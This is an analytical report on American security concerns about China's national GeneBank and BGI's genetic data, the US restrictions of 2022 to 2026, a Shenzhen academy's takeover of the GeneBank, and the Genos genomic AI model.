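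### The American argument about AI

The counterintelligence center, which warns American institutions about foreign spying, published its assessment in February 2021. The center argued that large genetic data sets from diverse populations help "foster new medical discoveries and cures" and advance China's AI industry. It considered American data especially attractive because the population is ethnically diverse. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a federal panel led by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, discussed the subject in its final report the next month.

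NSCAI's *Emerging Threats in the AI Era*, a chapter of that report, argues that BGI's "massive genomic data sets", together with global collection and a national push on AI, would make China "a formidable competitor in the bio realm". A footnote links BGI to the GeneBank, which the commission describes as the government's national genetic database. Elsewhere in the report, in a passage The Wire China quoted, the commission suggested that BGI may be "wittingly or unwittingly" gathering genetic data around the world for Chinese government databases.

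The records in the GeneBank only partly support the commission's wording. Foreign data reached a Chinese government database through BGI, but the known cases came from a cancer study, and nobody has shown that the state directed the transfer. The records also don't show that American women's data went there, because BGI didn't sell NIFTY in the United States. For Americans, the counterintelligence center cited other channels, including Chinese investment in US companies, cheap sequencing for American hospitals, and hacking. The commission added that BGI's Covid-19 tests might give it access to foreign genetic data. BGI said those tests did not collect patients' DNA.

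The economic part of the argument is the strongest. The Cell study had already linked genes to traits with cheap, shallow data, and *The pharmacogenomic landscape in the Chinese* (2025) later used tests from 206,640 people to catalogue nearly 1.6 million variants in genes that affect drug response. Foreign data would add variants that are rare in China. AI could plausibly help because many traits depend on thousands of variants, each with a tiny effect. But in 2021 the economic argument was still mostly a forecast. The method Nielsen described for the Cell study was association mapping, a statistical technique that does not depend on AI, and the counterintelligence center did not point to any medicine developed from foreign prenatal tests.

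Chinese researchers also have better sources of foreign data than NIFTY. BGI's *The Role of Biobanks in Empowering Global Scientific Research* (2025) says the company has approved access to UK Biobank, which follows the health of 500,000 volunteers. That is more people than all the overseas NIFTY customers of 2021, and their medical data is far more detailed. Unlike data on BGI's own servers, the British data must stay on a platform that blocks downloads of raw files.

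The center had firm evidence of surveillance inside China. It reported that authorities in Xinjiang had collected DNA from residents aged 12 to 65 and linked it to their identity numbers. It feared that China could similarly target foreigners by combining their genetic data with stolen records, such as those of some 78.8 million people from the health insurer Anthem, and then blackmailing them over an addiction or a mental illness. China's access to stolen records makes this possible, but no one has documented such a case with prenatal data. A NIFTY record has no name and only a tenth of a genome, so a spy would need a way to identify the woman and some luck to find anything compromising.

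The weapons claim is the most speculative. The commission warned that AI might make it possible to engineer a pathogen that targets people with particular genes. Elsa Kania, who studies Chinese military innovation, told The Wire China that military textbooks and journals in China discuss genetic weapons against ethnic groups. That is evidence of interest in the idea, but neither she nor the commission tied it to a programme using NIFTY data. Yves Moreau, a professor at the University of Leuven in Belgium, called such weapons "science fiction now" but "not completely unthinkable". Smith and Bernot note that some scholars warn against assuming that Chinese progress in genomics will lead directly to weapons.

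Abigail Coplin, a sociologist who studies China's biotechnology industry, saw a reason to keep American genetic data from BGI even without expecting the company to do anything "nefarious". She thought the diversity of the data could make Chinese companies very hard to compete with in medicine. Kania worried less about BGI's activities than about the United States' failure to create coherent rules for protecting genetic data from anyone who wanted it.

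## US restrictions, a new operator and AI models, 2022 to 2026

The United States has since written several of the rules that Kania found missing. Some name specific BGI companies, and others cover any organization in China. The difference matters because a public research academy in Shenzhen says it took over the GeneBank's management in July 2025, and the rules that name BGI do not name the academy.

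| Measure | Who it covers | What it restricts | Does it reach the GeneBank? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export listing, March 2023 | BGI Research and two other BGI units | American goods, software and technology | Yes, while BGI Research ran it |
| Pentagon list of Chinese military companies | BGI Genomics and MGI Tech | Defense Department contracts | No |
| Justice Department rule, April 2025 | Organizations in China and other designated countries | Bulk transfers of Americans' genomic data | Yes, whoever runs it |
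| BIOSECURE Act, December 2025 | Companies on a list due by 18 December 2026 | Federal spending on biotechnology | Not directly |

### Measures that name BGI companies

In March 2023, Nye and Sun report, the Commerce Department added three BGI units to its Entity List: BGI Research, Forensic Genomics International and BGI Tech Solutions, a Hong Kong company. American suppliers need a licence to send goods, software or technology to listed organizations. The department said the units' work on genetic data risked contributing to surveillance of ethnic minorities in China and to Chinese military programmes.

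Of the measures aimed at named companies, this listing affected the GeneBank most directly, because BGI Research then ran the GeneBank. The listing made American equipment harder to buy, but the GeneBank had opened with BGI's own sequencers, so it was less exposed than most laboratories. The listing did not affect the genetic data already in Shenzhen.

BGI has denied taking part in human rights abuses and has long maintained that the state does not control it. China's foreign ministry accused the United States of stretching the idea of national security to hold back Chinese companies. BGI's argument about state control is weaker for the GeneBank than for BGI itself, because the government owned the GeneBank.

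The Pentagon's list covers BGI Genomics, the group's medical testing company, and MGI Tech, which makes sequencers. Nye and Sun date both listings to January 2025, but the Pentagon first named BGI Genomics in October 2022. The list bars the Defense Department from contracting with these companies. It does not directly affect the GeneBank, because neither company operated it.

The BIOSECURE Act, which became law on 18 December 2025 as part of the annual defence bill, extends the same approach to the rest of the federal government. Agencies may not buy biotechnology equipment or services from a "biotechnology company of concern", or hire contractors that use them for the government's work. Earlier versions of the bill named BGI, but the final version gives the White House budget office until 18 December 2026 to publish a list of such companies. Biotechnology companies on the Pentagon's list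 qualify, so BGI Genomics and MGI Tech are very likely to appear. Listing the GeneBank's operator would only stop federal money from reaching it, and there is no sign that American agencies were paying the GeneBank for anything.

A US import ban over forced labour followed on 29 October 2026. Such a ban could reduce a Chinese company's US sales, but it does not affect what the GeneBank stores or who can use it.

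### The rule on Americans' genomes

Since April 2025, a Justice Department rule has prohibited bulk transfers of human genomic data to China and a few other countries. The rule, which grew out of an executive order of February 2024, applies to data on more than 100 Americans, even if their names have been removed. An American hospital would therefore break the rule by hiring a Chinese laboratory to analyse 150 patients' genomes.

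The rule would apply to a transfer to the GeneBank under either operator, so it does not depend on anyone identifying the right BGI subsidiary. But it governs transactions such as sales and service contracts, so scientists who share data without payment may fall outside it. It also protects only Americans, not the Slovenian and Spanish women whose records Reuters traced, and it can't retrieve data that left the United States before 2025.

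Two US health agencies added other restrictions in the same year. In April the National Institutes of Health (NIH) stopped giving institutions in China access to its controlled human data, such as individual volunteers' genomes and medical details. In June the Food and Drug Administration stopped new trials in which foreign laboratories would genetically engineer living cells taken from Americans. Until then, an exemption had let companies process trial samples, including DNA, in China.

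Chinese institutions can still get a great deal of American genetic data, because GenBank, the American public database, has no nationality restrictions. Nye and Sun describe American data as "freely available", which is true of those public sequences but not of human data as a whole. The most detailed American records were never open to everyone, and Chinese institutions can no longer apply to the NIH for them. Nye and Sun argue more convincingly that listing individual companies cannot close the gap, as the GeneBank's change of management illustrates.

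### The academy that took over

The Shenzhen Medical Academy of Research and Translation (SMART) is a public institution directly under the city government, according to its 2025 departmental budget, *2025年深圳医学科学院部门预算*. Its president is the structural biologist Nieng Yan. In November 2025, SMART (2025) announced a new web portal for what it called the SMART-National Biobank of China, and mentioned in passing that it had "assumed operational management of the Shenzhen National Genebank" on 1 July. The announcement gives no reason for the change and does not mention BGI.

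The three names leave some doubt about whether this is the same institution. The best evidence that it is the same is a job advertisement, SMART's *Recruitment*, in which the academy invites applications for "Director of The China National GeneBank". The academy would be unlikely to recruit a director for an institution that somebody else ran. SMART's 2026 budget, *2026年深圳医学科学院部门预算*, published on the city government's website, also lists strengthening the "Shenzhen National Genebank" among the academy's main goals. The 2025 budget had no such goal, which is consistent with a takeover later that year.

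So the GeneBank almost certainly has a new operator, but all the evidence comes from SMART, including what the city published. Neither BGI nor the central ministries that approved the GeneBank appear to have announced a transfer.

Nye and Sun's article, from the middle of 2026, still names BGI Research as the operator, citing a news report from September 2016, the week the GeneBank opened. That report is good evidence of the original arrangement, but it can't establish who operated the GeneBank in 2026, so the article doesn't really contradict SMART's account.

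BGI's own behaviour is loosely consistent with a handover. In April 2026 BGI Research organized an international biobanking congress at the group's Shenzhen headquarters, with participants from over 20 countries. Xu Xun, formerly the GeneBank's executive director, spoke at the opening as BGI's chief researcher. BGI Group's (2026) long account of the event does not mention the GeneBank, which BGI built and which is the best-known biobank in the city. If BGI still ran it, the company would probably have wanted to promote it there.

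### What BGI may have kept

"Operational management" could mean anything from a new director to a transfer of the whole institution. SMART has not explained who now employs the staff, who owns the sequencers, or whether BGI keeps any access to the samples and data.

SMART planned to spend 1.04 billion yuan (about $150 million) in 2026, 17.8% more than a year earlier. It attributed the increase to a larger payroll, a larger fund for medical research, and running costs at two other sites. SMART did not list the GeneBank among the reasons, and the GeneBank has no budget line of its own.

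SMART's basic budget for electricity, water and property management rose by about 22.8 million yuan. The two other sites account for 20.9 million of that, which leaves less than 2 million yuan for the GeneBank, surely too little to run a building full of sequencers, supercomputers and freezers. Someone else is presumably still paying most of the GeneBank's bills. It could be BGI or another part of the city government, but the budget doesn't show which.

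There is also weak evidence, however, that some of SMART's equipment may have come from the GeneBank. In October 2024 SMART had three pieces of equipment worth more than 1 million yuan each, and a year later it had 73. Seventy such machines would cost at least 70 million yuan, but SMART's entire equipment budget for 2025 was 53 million. But SMART was fitting out new laboratories, and it could have bought equipment late in 2024 or with money from outside that budget.

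The future of CNSA, the GeneBank's sequence archive, is also unclear. SMART's portal has its own data submission system, a sample catalogue, more than a dozen databases and a site for preprints, which are papers released before peer review. SMART did not explain whether the new submission system replaces CNSA or is built on it. This matters to scientists outside China too, because more than 1,500 papers rely on data in the archive, and readers need the accession numbers in those papers to keep working.

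SMART may also draw the GeneBank closer to CNCB, the larger national archive in Beijing. On 3 July 2025, two days after the takeover, Yan led a ten-member delegation there. The two sides discussed managing biomedical data and sharing resources, SMART (2025) reported, and Yan described their strengths as complementary. The timing suggests a link to the takeover, but the report does not mention the GeneBank, and neither side has announced anything close to a merger of the two archives.

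### What a public operator means for the American concern

If SMART now buys the GeneBank's equipment, the export listing of BGI Research no longer covers those purchases by name, but an American supplier would still need a licence if BGI Research were a party to the sale. Exporters therefore have a practical reason to find out whether BGI's staff still work there. Nobody has produced evidence that the change of operator was meant to avoid the listing, though that would be an obvious motive. Shenzhen may simply have wanted its new medical academy to have a biobank.

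The handover also brings the data closer to state control. Much of the American argument in 2021 was about whether Chinese law could force BGI, a company, to hand over the data it held. That question matters much less for an institution that the city runs and funds. SMART says it has written data and privacy policies and had lawyers assess them. Such policies can restrain researchers who apply for data, but they are unlikely to restrain the government that runs the academy.

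The change could nonetheless reduce the flow of new foreign data. The Spanish and Slovenian women's records reached Shenzhen because the company that ran the GeneBank also sold prenatal tests in Europe. SMART has no comparable business abroad, and it describes its task as collecting "China's unique" biological resources. BGI's scientists could still continue to deposit foreign data, as researchers anywhere can. For people outside China, a reduced flow of foreign data may be the more important effect of the change, since the GeneBank already belonged to the government.

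### Genos and the data behind it

In October 2025, BGI Research and Zhejiang Lab, a research institute in Hangzhou, released Genos, a genomic model that is the clearest test so far of the American warnings about AI. A genomic model learns from DNA much as a chatbot learns from text. Developers typically train it to predict missing or upcoming letters in a sequence, and it picks up patterns that may reveal what a stretch of DNA does. Researchers can then test how changing one letter alters the model's predictions, which may help them find the mutation behind a rare disease.

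Genos has 10 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. People's Daily's *架AI之桥 解生命密码* (2026) ("Building an AI bridge to decode life") calls it the first human genome model of that size. Evo 2, an American model trained on species from across the tree of life rather than on humans alone, already had 40 billion. Genos can take in a million DNA letters at a time while still distinguishing single letters, using a "mixture of experts" design in which only some parts of the model process any given input.

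A million letters is only about one three-thousandth of a human genome. Liu Junchen, a researcher at Zhejiang Lab, is trying to give the model's next version a kind of memory, so that it can take account of a person's wider genetic make-up while it analyses one region. His colleague Deng Kaiwen at BGI Research is working on the problem of DNA folding. Folding inside the cell can bring distant regions together and let them influence the same gene, which a model that processes DNA as a flat string of letters easily misses.

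The developers trained Genos on 636 human genomes assembled "telomere to telomere", or from one end of each chromosome to the other with almost no gaps. Earlier models had relied mainly on the standard reference genome, which represents human variation poorly. According to People's Daily, the turning point came when the Human Pangenome Reference Consortium, an international project with NIH funding, openly released high-quality genomes from many populations. The team then found that training on more people's genomes made the model better at recognizing human variants.

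BGI's own collaborators report that diverse data helped, which supports one part of the American case. US officials had argued in 2021 that diverse genetic data would help China build better AI. But the key data came from an open release that American taxpayers had helped to fund. None of the measures against BGI could have kept it from Chinese developers without closing it to everyone else too.

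Whether Genos also used private data from the GeneBank is harder to establish. People's Daily does not mention the GeneBank or give the source of all 636 genomes. The consortium's 2025 release covered a little over 200 people. Everyone inherits two copies of the genome, and researchers often count each separately. Counted that way, the release would provide somewhat more than 400 genomes, leaving perhaps 200 from elsewhere. Other open projects or BGI could have supplied them. The newspaper says BGI contributed its experience and accumulated data to the partnership. There is no published evidence that any training data came from closed files in the GeneBank.

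The foreign women's prenatal tests, at least, are very unlikely to have been in this training set, because they yield only scattered fragments and Genos learned from complete chromosomes. The training set is also much smaller than the collections at issue in debates about bulk collection. At one byte per letter, 636 genomes come to about 2 terabytes, or roughly 0.01% of the archive's 16.3 PB in 2024. This comparison exaggerates the difference, since finished genomes take up far less space than the raw reads behind them. But for a model like Genos, a few hundred high-quality genomes are more useful than millions of shallow ones. Shallow data are more useful for population studies like the one BGI published in 2018.

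Nearly 40 hospitals, universities and other institutions have worked with the team, but People's Daily reports no diagnosis or drug that came from the model, and gives no test scores. Liu Shiping, a chief scientist at BGI Research, said the model's understanding of the human genome was still not deep enough. The team has since developed OneGenome, which combines DNA sequences with biomedical knowledge and is meant to be easier for other scientists to use.

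SMART plans to link its stored samples to patients' clinical characteristics and molecular data. This could make the GeneBank more valuable for AI, because DNA alone gives a model little information about who became ill. SMART's 2026 goals also include an "AI-enabled" national centre for biomedical data. If SMART succeeds, the GeneBank will hold the kind of records that Genos did not need but later medical models probably will. Most of these records would presumably come from Chinese patients, whom none of the American rules were written to protect.
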